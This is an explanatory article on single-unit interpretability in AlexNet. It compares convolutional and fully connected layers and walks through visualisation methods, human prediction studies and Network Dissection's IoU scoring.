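# Why convolutional networks such as AlexNet show more interpretable single units than fully connected networks

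## Convolutional layers, fully connected layers and what counts as a unit

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition contest. With five guesses per picture, their entry missed the right category on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The winning entry combined the predictions of seven networks, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. One such network alone missed about 18%.

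Many parts of AlexNet respond to something a person can name, such as an edge at a certain angle, a texture, a dog's face or a lamp, even though training doesn't specify what any internal part should represent. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means that most of its layers apply the same small patterns of weights across the image. Many people believe that fully connected networks, an older and simpler design, have far fewer nameable parts. To judge that belief, we need to know what the two designs compute, what counts as one part, and what makes a part interpretable.

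### From a neuron to a channel

A neuron in such a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. AlexNet uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, chose it because it made training faster. A small convolutional network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with the older tanh function. Training adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time so that the final outputs come closer to the labels.

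Neurons come in layers. In a fully connected layer every neuron takes input from every neuron of the layer below and has its own weight for each. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, neuron $j$ computes

$$y_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

A fully connected layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so the order of its inputs is arbitrary. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, and shuffled the weights to match, the layer's outputs would not change.

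A convolutional layer does depend on which pixels are neighbours. Its basic part is the filter, a small block of weights. In AlexNet's first layer, conv1, a filter covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The layer places the filter on one patch of the image, computes the weighted sum, adds the bias and applies the ReLU. Then it moves the filter four pixels along (this step is the stride) and does the same again, until it has covered the image. The grid of responses from one filter is a channel, also known as a feature map. For channel $k$ at grid position $(p, q)$, counting from zero, conv1 computes

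$$y_k(p,q) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{u=0}^{10}\sum_{v=0}^{10}\sum_{c=1}^{3} w_k(u,v,c)\;x(4p+u,\;4q+v,\;c)\Big)$$

This is the fully connected formula with two restrictions. The sum runs over one small patch instead of the whole image, which is what "local connections" means. And the weights $w_k$ do not depend on $p$ or $q$, so every position uses the same ones, which is weight sharing. Written as a fully connected layer, the weight from input $(r, s, c)$ to the neuron at $(p, q)$ in channel $k$ is

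$$W_{(k,p,q),(r,s,c)} = \begin{cases} w_k(r-4p,\;s-4q,\;c) & \text{if } 0 \le r-4p \le 10 \text{ and } 0 \le s-4q \le 10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The pattern is easier to see on a small case. Take a row of five pixels and a filter with the weights 1, 0 and −1, moved one pixel at a time. It fits at three positions, so the fully connected version has three neurons, one per row of this table of weights:

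$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row repeats the row above, moved one place to the right, and every weight outside the filter's patch is zero. If the pixels' brightness values are 9, 9, 2, 2, 2, the three neurons give 7, 7, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, so that the values are 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, the neurons give 0, 7, 7. The responses also move one place to the right, a property called translation equivariance.

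*Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, part of the notes for Stanford's CS231n course, points out that the same rewriting works for any convolutional layer. A wide enough fully connected layer can therefore compute everything that a convolutional layer computes, including every one of AlexNet's filters. If the two designs end up with different units, the difference must come from the weights that training produces.

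Convolutional and fully connected layers do not differ in the function they apply after the sum. In slides that share the paper's title, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe both as linear filters followed by a nonlinearity that acts on each number separately.

### Shifts, pooling and receptive fields

Weiler explains in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* that weight sharing and translation equivariance imply each other. Local connections are a separate choice. A layer could share very large filters across positions and still be equivariant. A layer with local connections but different weights at every position, which CS231n calls a locally connected layer, is not equivariant.

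In a real network, the property holds only approximately. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that it holds if one ignores pooling and stride. Weiler specifies that with a stride above one, it is guaranteed only for shifts by whole multiples of the stride. For conv1, these are multiples of 4 pixels. By conv5, the last convolutional layer, the combined stride is 16 pixels, so the shifts must be multiples of 16. Even for these shifts, the property can fail near the image borders.

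Much of that growth comes from pooling, which replaces the responses in a small neighbourhood with a single number. AlexNet takes the largest response in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods are two steps apart, so they overlap, and a channel of 55 by 55 responses shrinks to 27 by 27. Pooling has no weights. It discards some detail about where a response occurred, but it treats each channel separately, so it never mixes responses from different filters.

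The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the image that can affect it. (CS231n uses the term for the filter size, which matches this meaning only in the first layer.) In conv1 it is 11 pixels square. A neuron in the second layer, conv2, takes a 5 by 5 patch of pooled conv1 responses as input. Neighbouring pooled responses are 8 pixels apart in the image, and each depends on a region 19 pixels across, so the conv2 neuron's receptive field is 4 × 8 + 19 = 51 pixels square. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives 163 pixels square in conv5. In the fully connected layers, the receptive field is the whole image.

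### AlexNet layer by layer

AlexNet has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8). Pooling follows conv1, conv2 and conv5. The filter sizes and layer widths below come from Krizhevsky and colleagues. The weight totals come from multiplying these figures and exclude biases.

| Layer | Units | Weights into each neuron | Positions | Neurons | Distinct weights |
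|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 55 × 55 | 290,400 | 34,848 |
| conv2 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 | 27 × 27 | 186,624 | 307,200 |
| conv3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 | 13 × 13 | 64,896 | 884,736 |
| conv4 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 13 × 13 | 64,896 | 663,552 |
| conv5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 13 × 13 | 43,264 | 442,368 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 | 1 | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
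| fc7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 1 | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

The last layer, fc8, has one neuron per category, and a final step turns its 1,000 outputs into probabilities.

Filters in conv2 have a depth of 48, half of conv1's 96 channels, because the network was too big for a single 2012 graphics card. Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the filters on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Filters in conv2, conv4 and conv5 therefore take input from only half of the channels below, while conv3 and the fully connected layers take input from all of them.

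The weights add up to about 61 million, close to the 60 million that the paper reports, and the fully connected layers hold 96% of them. But the convolutional layers do most of the arithmetic, because they reuse each weight at every position. Dive into Deep Learning reports that in a slightly smaller variant of the network, they do 95% of the multiplications with 8% of the parameters.

### The conv1 count, and 224 against 227

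The strength of the two restrictions is clearest in conv1. The layer applies each of its 96 filters at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, which gives 290,400 neurons. A fully connected layer computing the same outputs would need the same number of neurons, each with a weight for every number in the image (227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587). For each neuron, 363 of those weights would be copies of the filter's weights and the other 154,224 would be zero.

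| Wiring of a layer with conv1's 290,400 neurons | Weights per neuron | Distinct weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 154,587 | 44,892,064,800 |
| Local, without sharing | 363 | 105,415,200 |
| Local, with sharing (conv1) | 363 | 34,848 |

Local connections cut the number of weights by a factor of about 426, and sharing weights cuts it by a further factor of 3,025. CS231n gives 105,705,600 parameters for local connections without sharing because it also counts one bias per neuron.

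These figures are for an image 227 pixels wide, although the paper gives 224. A filter 11 pixels wide that moves in steps of 4 across an image of width $n$ fits at $(n-11)/4 + 1$ positions. This is exactly 55 for a width of 227 but 54.25 for 224, which software that rounds down turns into 54, the figure in Dive into Deep Learning. The correct number is almost certainly 55, because the paper lists 186,624 neurons for conv2, which equals 27 × 27 × 256, and pooling turns 55 positions into 27 but would turn 54 into 26. The paper also lists 253,440 neurons for conv1, which equals 55 × 48 × 96, but this is probably a mistake because the grid should be square.

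The course notes' guess about the missing pixels is that Krizhevsky added three pixels of zeros around the edge and did not mention it. If so, the picture was 224 pixels wide and the filters covered a width of 227. The Computer History Museum published the original program in March 2025 (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*), so anyone can now check the code. The choice of size barely affects the comparison with a fully connected layer, because each neuron would need 150,528 weights with 224 pixels instead of 154,587, a difference of under 3%.

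### Channels and neurons as units

In the table, conv5 has 43,264 neurons but only 256 units. The 169 neurons in each conv5 channel share the same weights, so they respond to the same pattern in different places, and it makes sense to count them as one unit. A unit is therefore a whole channel in a convolutional layer and a single neuron in a fully connected layer. CS231n shows that one can rewrite a fully connected layer as a convolutional layer whose filters are as large as the input. Each filter then fits at only one position, so each fc6 neuron is also a channel, with a single entry.

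Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, count each conv5 filter as one unit, which gives 256 units in conv5 and 4,096 in each of fc6 and fc7. Percentages need care because a tenth of conv5 is about 26 units, while a tenth of fc6 is about 410. For one photograph, a conv5 unit also produces a 13 by 13 map of responses, while an fc6 unit produces one number with no location attached. Reducing the conv5 map to a single score requires choosing between its largest response and its average, and the choice may change the result.

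### Two different comparisons

The claim that convolutional networks have more interpretable units than fully connected ones runs two comparisons together.

One comparison stays inside AlexNet and sets conv1 to conv5 against fc6 and fc7. Both groups are trained on the same images and labels, but the fully connected layers are closer to the output and have more units. Krizhevsky and colleagues also applied dropout only to fc6 and fc7, setting each neuron's output to zero at random half of the time during training so that no neuron could depend on particular others. And because fc6 takes its input from conv5, its units build on five layers of convolution. A nameable unit in fc6 is therefore weak evidence about what a network without any convolution would learn. The output layer, fc8, should be left out of the comparison because each of its units is trained to represent a given category.

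The other comparison is between a convolutional network and a fully connected network trained on the same images. This is closer to what the claim means, but much harder to do at AlexNet's scale. A fully connected layer as wide as conv1 would need about 180 gigabytes for its weights alone, at four bytes each, while AlexNet's graphics cards had 3 gigabytes apiece. The comparison therefore requires smaller images or narrower layers. On the 32 by 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, a common test set, a fully connected neuron in the first layer needs only 3,072 weights, but the result then concerns small images and small networks.

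### What "interpretable" can mean

People who call a unit interpretable may have any of four things in mind.

The most direct test of whether a unit is interpretable is whether people can name what it responds to. A researcher collects the photographs that drive the unit hardest, or makes artificial images that do so (activation maximisation), and asks what they have in common. The result depends a good deal on the instructions people are given. Gale and colleagues showed paid volunteers panels of 100 artificial images per unit and asked whether the images shared an object, an animal or a place. A shared colour, shape or texture counted as a "no", so a perfect stripe detector would fail, though most people would call it interpretable.

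A unit may also match labelled regions of images. To test this, people mark in advance which pixels in many images show concepts such as a lamp or grass, and a program measures how much those pixels overlap with the places where the unit responds strongly. Nobody has to inspect the unit, but the test can only find concepts that people have labelled. It also needs a map of where in the image the unit responds, which convolutional channels have but fully connected neurons don't.

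A third sense is class selectivity, which means that a unit responds more to one of the network's output categories than to the others. Measuring it requires no map or human judge, so it applies equally to both kinds of layer. Class selectivity differs from nameability, and a unit can have either property without the other. A unit that responds to wheels is easy to name but not selective, since cars, buses and bicycles all activate it. A unit that is highly selective for one breed of dog may be responding to a cue that nobody can put into words.

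In the last sense, a unit is interpretable if people can predict its responses. After studying examples, a person sees new images and predicts which will activate the unit. This is a stricter test than naming, because a name can fit the strongest responses but not the weaker ones. A unit whose top images all show lamps may also respond moderately to mushrooms and umbrellas, which a person who had settled on "lamp" would not predict.

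Gale and colleagues suggest that researchers may have reached opposite conclusions about single units because they studied different networks trained on different tasks and used measures that are not comparable.

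## What the early visualisations of AlexNet showed

The first evidence that people can interpret AlexNet's units came from the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, which showed all 96 conv1 filters as small colour tiles. Only first-layer filters can be displayed this way, because each one's 363 weights correspond one for one to the red, green and blue values of an 11 by 11 patch. Each tile also shows the filter's ideal input, since of all patches with the same overall contrast, the one proportional to the weights gives the largest weighted sum. Many of the tiles show stripes at a particular angle and spacing, and others show blobs of colour.

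The 48 filters on one graphics card mostly respond to stripes regardless of colour, while most of the 48 on the other card respond to particular colours. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this split in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although which card had the colour filters varied. They attributed the split to the restricted wiring between the cards. If they are right, it is an early case of wiring influencing what single units learn.

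The same paper shows no single units from the fully connected layers. Instead, it compares all 4,096 fc7 responses together to find the training photographs closest to a test photograph. These often show the same kind of object in a different pose. So from the start, researchers looked at AlexNet's convolutional layers one unit at a time and at its fully connected layers as a whole.

### Tracing a response back to the pixels

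Printing weights stops being useful at conv2, because each filter's weights there apply to 48 conv1 channels instead of three colours. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead traced single responses back to the image using a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the trained network's operations in reverse.

The network processes a photograph as usual, and the researcher then picks one response in one channel and sets all the others in that layer to zero. The deconvnet works from that layer down to the pixels, repeating up to three steps at each layer. First, it undoes the pooling. Max pooling discards the position of the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the program stores these positions on the way up. The deconvnet uses them to put each value back in place and fills the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros. Second, it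 applies the ReLU, because responses in a convolutional network are never negative. Third, it applies the transposed filter, which multiplies each remaining value by the filter's weights and adds the result to the patch that the filter originally covered.

The earlier filter, with weights 1, 0 and −1, gives the responses 7, 6 and 0 on five pixels with brightness values 9, 8, 2, 2, 2. Pooling over all three responses keeps the 7 and stores its position, the first. The projection back to pixels returns the 7 to that position, which gives 7, 0, 0. The ReLU changes nothing, and the transposed filter produces 7, 0, −7, 0, 0, a picture of an edge on the left. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the brightness values become 9, 9, 8, 2, 2 and the responses become 1, 7 and 6. The pooled value is still 7, but the stored position is now the second, so the picture becomes 0, 7, 0, −7, 0.

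The pooled value is the same in both cases, so the two pictures differ only because of the stored positions, which come from the photograph. A deconvnet picture therefore reflects both the unit and one particular image. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that each picture resembles a small piece of the original photograph. The stored positions seem to matter a good deal. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of an all-convolutional network without max pooling.

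### What each layer responded to

Zeiler and Fergus trained a network very similar to AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs. For a random subset of channels in layers 2 to 5, they showed the nine strongest responses to the validation images, each as a deconvnet picture beside the matching image patch. Random selection kept them from showing only the best-looking channels.

Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 channels were more specific to particular categories, with one for dog faces and another for birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. For one layer 5 channel, the nine patches appear to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures all highlight the grass in the background. Someone who saw only the patches would probably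 have called that channel uninterpretable.

To check whether deconvnet pictures show what causes a response, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the total response of the strongest layer 5 channel. The response fell sharply when the square covered the structure in the deconvnet picture. They print three examples, which show that the method can work but not how often it does. In two of the three, the strongest channel and the final classification depended on different parts of the image. In one of these, the channel responded to the text on a car, while the predicted category depended most on the wheel.

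The best-known early pictures of "AlexNet" units come from a network that Zeiler and Fergus altered after visualising AlexNet itself. AlexNet's own units looked worse. Its first layer, conv1, had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between. The conv2 pictures showed aliasing, false patterns that arise when a network samples an image too coarsely, in this case every four pixels. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first filters from 11 to 7 pixels across and the stride from 4 to 2, which gave cleaner pictures and better classification. They also removed the split between graphics cards.

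One experiment in the paper compares a convolutional layer with a fully connected one, again as whole layers. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently this changed each layer's responses, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In layer 5, the scores were between 0.067 and 0.079 for an eye or the nose, and 0.107 for random parts of the dog. In layer 7, the equivalent of fc7, they were 0.068 to 0.069 for an eye or the nose and 0.073 for random parts, a difference within the margin of error. Layer 5 seems to represent face parts in a way that layer 7 doesn't, at least for these five dogs.

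### Top regions, live video and synthetic images

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, used a simpler method with no reverse pass. They treated a single unit as an object detector. They trained AlexNet further to detect 20 kinds of object, then ran it on about 10 million image regions. They sorted the regions by the unit's response, removed near-duplicates and showed the top ones. The units came from pool5, the pooled output of conv5. Pool5 has 256 channels, each with a 6 by 6 grid of responses.

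The main figure by Girshick and colleagues shows six units, which they chose as a representative sample. Some matched a nameable concept, such as people or text. Others responded to red blobs or to a material property, such as shiny reflections. One responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Researchers now call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Girshick and colleagues concluded that the layer combines a small number of units tuned to object classes with a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material. This is a more modest claim than the popular view that the network is full of object detectors.

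In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) describe a program that feeds live webcam video to a near-copy of AlexNet. It displays every channel as a small greyscale image, so conv5 appears as 256 tiles of 13 by 13 responses. By moving objects in front of the camera, they found channels in conv4 and conv5 that responded to faces, text, flowers and fruit. Channel 151 of conv5 responded to human faces, a cat's face and lions' faces, across changes in size, pose and lighting. ImageNet has no category for faces or text, so presumably the network learned to detect them because they help to identify things that do have a category.

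The two kinds of layer also appeared to differ in how stable their responses were. When the webcam showed nothing from the 1,000 categories, small changes in the input, even camera noise, noticeably altered the responses in fc6, fc7 and the output. Much of the computation in the lower layers was more stable. This was observed while using the tool, not measured, but it is one of the few early remarks that compare AlexNet's convolutional units with its fully connected ones.

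Their second tool performs activation maximisation, a method that Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had introduced in 2009. It starts from some image $\mathbf{x}$ and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the response $a_i(\mathbf{x})$ of unit $i$. Left to itself, this procedure tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns that look like nothing in particular. Yosinski and colleagues therefore followed each step with a correction $r_\theta$ that makes the image more natural:

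$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = r_\theta\big(\mathbf{x}_t + \eta\,\nabla a_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla a_i$ points in the direction in which the response rises fastest. One correction shrinks all pixel values by a small fraction, $r_\theta(\mathbf{x}) = (1-\theta)\,\mathbf{x}$, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate. Another blurs the image slightly, and a third removes pixels with small values. The corrections worked better together than individually.

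The corrections make the images harder to interpret. Both the unit and the blurring contribute to an image that looks like a cat's fur and ears, and a viewer cannot separate their effects. But the method treats convolutional and fully connected layers equally, because it only needs an activation to increase, whether that of a conv5 channel or an fc6 unit.

### Asking raters instead of authors

In all of these studies, the people who built the tools also named the units. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey of the field, calls this a major limitation because the interpretation is subjective and usually rests on the authors' own inspection.

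In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name what individual units responded to. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One had learned the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories. The other, Places-CNN, had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any object labels.

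For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped to the region where it responded. The worker described the common theme in free text, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. As a check, workers had to reject three images with strongly negative scores before they could submit. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted its theme, and Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 75%, or 45 of the 60.

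About 60% of the units in each layer passed. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and later ones had more for objects and scenes. In pool5 of Places-CNN, 141 of the 256 units (55%) detected objects. Fifteen units detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a different type of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, but Places-CNN had more object detectors overall, even though only the ImageNet network was trained on object categories.

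The 40% of units that missed the bar deserve as much attention as the 60% that passed. They include units to which a worker gave a name that too few images matched, so the failures are partly failures of that one name. The workers also judged only convolutional and pooled layers. Zhou and colleagues therefore established that many units in AlexNet's convolutional layers are nameable, but not that they are more nameable than units in fc6 or fc7. (In 2017, several of the same researchers replaced the workers with an automatic comparison against labelled pixels, called Network Dissection.)

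### The advantage of having a position

Each response of a conv5 channel has a position, so a researcher can take the largest one and crop the photograph to the pixels that could have affected it. An fc6 response has no position, so the viewer sees the whole photograph. If the nine top photographs for an fc6 unit all contain a lamp, they also contain walls, tables and people, and the viewer must pick out the lamp.

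How much cropping removes depends on how the researcher measures the receptive field. The architecture sets an upper limit on its size. To measure the area that matters in practice, Zhou and colleagues covered a square of 11 by 11 pixels in a top image, recorded how much the unit's response changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions. They then centred the resulting map on the place where the unit had responded most, and averaged the maps from many images. The table gives the receptive field widths in pixels for the ImageNet network. The shares are the areas of squares with those widths relative to a 227 by 227 image.

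| Layer | Width from the architecture | Share of image | Measured width | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 0.7% | 17.9 | 0.6% |
| pool2 | 67 | 9% | 36.7 | 3% |
| conv3 | 99 | 19% | 51.1 | 5% |
| conv4 | 131 | 33% | 60.4 | 7% |
| pool5 | 195 | 74% | 70.3 | 10% |

In the early layers, cropping leaves the viewer only a small part of the image to interpret, whether the researcher crops to the architectural limit of the receptive field or to its measured width. In pool5, cropping to the architectural limit hides only a quarter of the image, whereas cropping to the measured width hides nine tenths.

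Cropping the conv5 images is reasonable, because showing where a response comes from is part of describing the unit accurately. But when cropped conv5 images are compared with whole photographs for fc6, some of the apparent difference in interpretability comes from how the images are displayed.

Researchers could visualise fully connected units in much the same way as convolutional ones. Covering parts of an image and recording the change in response works for any unit, although an fc6 unit has no position on which to centre the resulting map. The method of Girshick and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it enlarges each image region to fill the network's whole input, so the regions that most activate an fc6 unit would also be crops around possible objects. Their system already computed fc6 and fc7 responses for every region, but their published visualisations show only pool5 units.

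A conv5 channel's top nine images may also look more alike than an fc6 unit's because they are chosen from more candidates. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so a search for an fc6 unit's strongest responses has 50,000 candidates. A conv5 channel has 169 positions, so the same search has 50,000 × 169, or about 8.5 million. Neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the image, which makes the effective number smaller, but the top nine still come from a more extreme tail of the responses. This explanation is plausible but untested.

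Live video also exaggerates the difference, because a bright spot in channel 151 appears to follow a face as it moves across the picture. Translation equivariance guarantees most of that movement, so even a channel with random weights would produce a pattern that moved with the face. The evidence that channel 151 detects faces is that it responds to many different faces and not to other things. An fc6 unit could pass the same test, even though it has no spatial position.

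### How well the pictures predict responses

The top images for a unit show only its strongest responses, so they can miss weaker responses to other things. Girshick and colleagues printed 16 regions for each unit out of about 10 million. Yosinski and colleagues found that the nine top images for channel 2 of conv5 all show dog faces, although the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthetic images partly showed this other response.

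Synthetic images have a similar weakness, because each run of the optimisation may find only one of the things that activate a unit. *Feature Visualization*, an online article on the method, describes attempts to find more of them by starting the optimisation from varied photographs. Coherent top images also don't prove that single units are special, since Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units have them too.

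Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test on intermediate layers of whether pictures of a unit help people predict what it will do. They used Inception V1, a later and deeper convolutional network than AlexNet. People saw images that drove a channel very strongly and very weakly, and then chose which of two new photographs would also drive it strongly. Someone guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

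Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when guided by synthetic images and 92% of the time when guided by ordinary photographs, and they were faster and more confident with the photographs. Assuming that people either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they knew it in 64% and 84% of trials. Without any guide, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When people saw only one strongly activating image instead of a full set, accuracy dropped to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

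Participants did only slightly better on channels that earlier authors had picked out as especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This eases the worry that published examples are unrepresentative, though with so few participants a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Experts did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, which suggests that people can predict a channel's responses without being able to name what it detects.

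The test does not resolve the objection about extremes, because the two photographs in each trial came from opposite ends of the channel's range. Borowski and colleagues chose them this way to find the best performance that people could achieve. A person who thought Yosinski's channel 2 responded only to dog faces would probably do well at such a task and never discover that it also responds to flowers.

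A follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), asked people for finer judgements. In total, 323 online workers and two experts completed more than 12,000 trials. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and people chose the copy that would still activate the unit strongly. Choosing well requires knowing which part of the image the unit responds to, whereas people can often tell the images that activate a channel most strongly from those that activate it least by their general look.

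## Scoring convolutional units against labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of units. It treats the places where a unit responds strongly as a rough outline of something in the picture, then looks for the labelled concept that best fits the outline.

### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues assembled the labelled pictures by merging five existing collections into one, called Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories and contains 63,305 images, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022).

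| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, probably because some words count in more than one category (a door can be an object or a part of a house). Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The other labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as cat, leg and black.

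Some concepts in Broden have far more examples than others, since it includes any concept with at least ten images. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018), which reused Broden to train a network that outlines objects, kept only the object classes with at least 50 images and 50,000 pixels.

### From a map of responses to a score

For each unit $k$, the program runs the network on every Broden image $\mathbf{x}$ and stores the unit's map of responses, $A_k(\mathbf{x})$. It then finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these responses exceed, counting every position in every image. A conv5 unit gives 169 responses per image, or about 10.7 million in total, and about 53,000 of them exceed the threshold, which is less than one per image on average. Each unit has its own threshold, so the same fraction of responses exceeds it whether the unit responds strongly or weakly.

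The map is much coarser than the labels. In conv5 it has 13 by 13 entries, while the image is more than 200 pixels wide. The program enlarges the map to the size of the image by placing each response at the centre of its receptive field and filling the gaps with weighted averages of the neighbouring responses (bilinear interpolation). The pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the unit's mask, $M_k(\mathbf{x})$.

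The program compares this mask with $L_c(\mathbf{x})$, the pixels labelled with concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

The bars stand for a number of pixels. The numerator counts pixels in both the mask and the label, and the denominator counts those in at least one of them. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The sums leave out images with no labels in the concept's category, since an image in which nobody labelled materials can't be used to test whether a unit detects wood.

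The program does this for every unit and every concept. Each unit takes the name of its best-scoring concept, and if that score is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector. For each layer, they count the different concepts that its units detect, so fifteen units that detect dogs add only one to the total. They use this count to compare a layer with random mixtures of its own channels, and to compare training conditions, tasks and architectures.

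### How lenient is a cut-off of 0.04?

Suppose that a unit's mask has 2,000 pixels in total, a concept has 3,000, and the two share 200. The union has 2,000 + 3,000 − 200 = 4,800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/4,800 = 0.042. The unit passes, although only a tenth of its mask is on the concept. With the same two areas, larger overlaps give these scores:

| Shared pixels | IoU | Share of the mask on the concept | Share of the concept covered |
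|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.042 | 10% | 7% |
| 500 | 0.111 | 25% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 50% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 0.667 | 100% | 67% |

Even the best units score well below 1. The project page for *Network Dissection* shows 30 units that Bau and colleagues selected from three later networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a sceptical review of the idea that single units represent concepts, calls the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and says Bau and colleagues never justify it.

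The objection is fair as far as the word "detector" goes, but 0.04 is still far above chance. A mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, because the threshold makes it so. If a concept also covers 0.5% and has nothing to do with the unit, only 0.5% of the mask will fall on it, and the IoU will be about 0.0025. The cut-off is 16 times that. (The program keeps the best of more than a thousand concepts, so the effective chance level is somewhat higher.)

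The fixed size of the mask also makes a high score impossible for most concepts, because the IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a mask that lies entirely inside it scores at most 0.1. If it covers more than 12.5%, no unit can pass the cut-off. If it covers only 0.05%, even a mask that contains all of those pixels is ten times too big and scores at most 0.1. These limits are approximate, since the mask may cover more or less than 0.5% of the images in a given sum, but they mean that a unit that scores 0.1 may be an excellent detector or a poor one.

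Bau and colleagues report that using other cut-offs changes how many units count as detectors but not the order of the networks. A layer's detector count is therefore hard to interpret on its own, while comparing two layers scored the same way is safer.

The choice of 0.5% also affects which name a unit gets. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied this share of responses from 0.25% to 4% for AlexNet's conv5. With a larger share, more units matched general concepts such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched horses and another matched paintings, but at larger shares both best matched the colour brown. They prefer the strict threshold because it brings out what is specific to each unit. With that threshold, "horse detector" describes only the unit's strongest responses, as a set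 of top images does.

The IoU formula withstands testing better than the cut-off. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit. They checked whether the score falls when they delete half of the concept's labels at random, and whether it falls when they add wrong labels. IoU was one of five measures that passed both tests.

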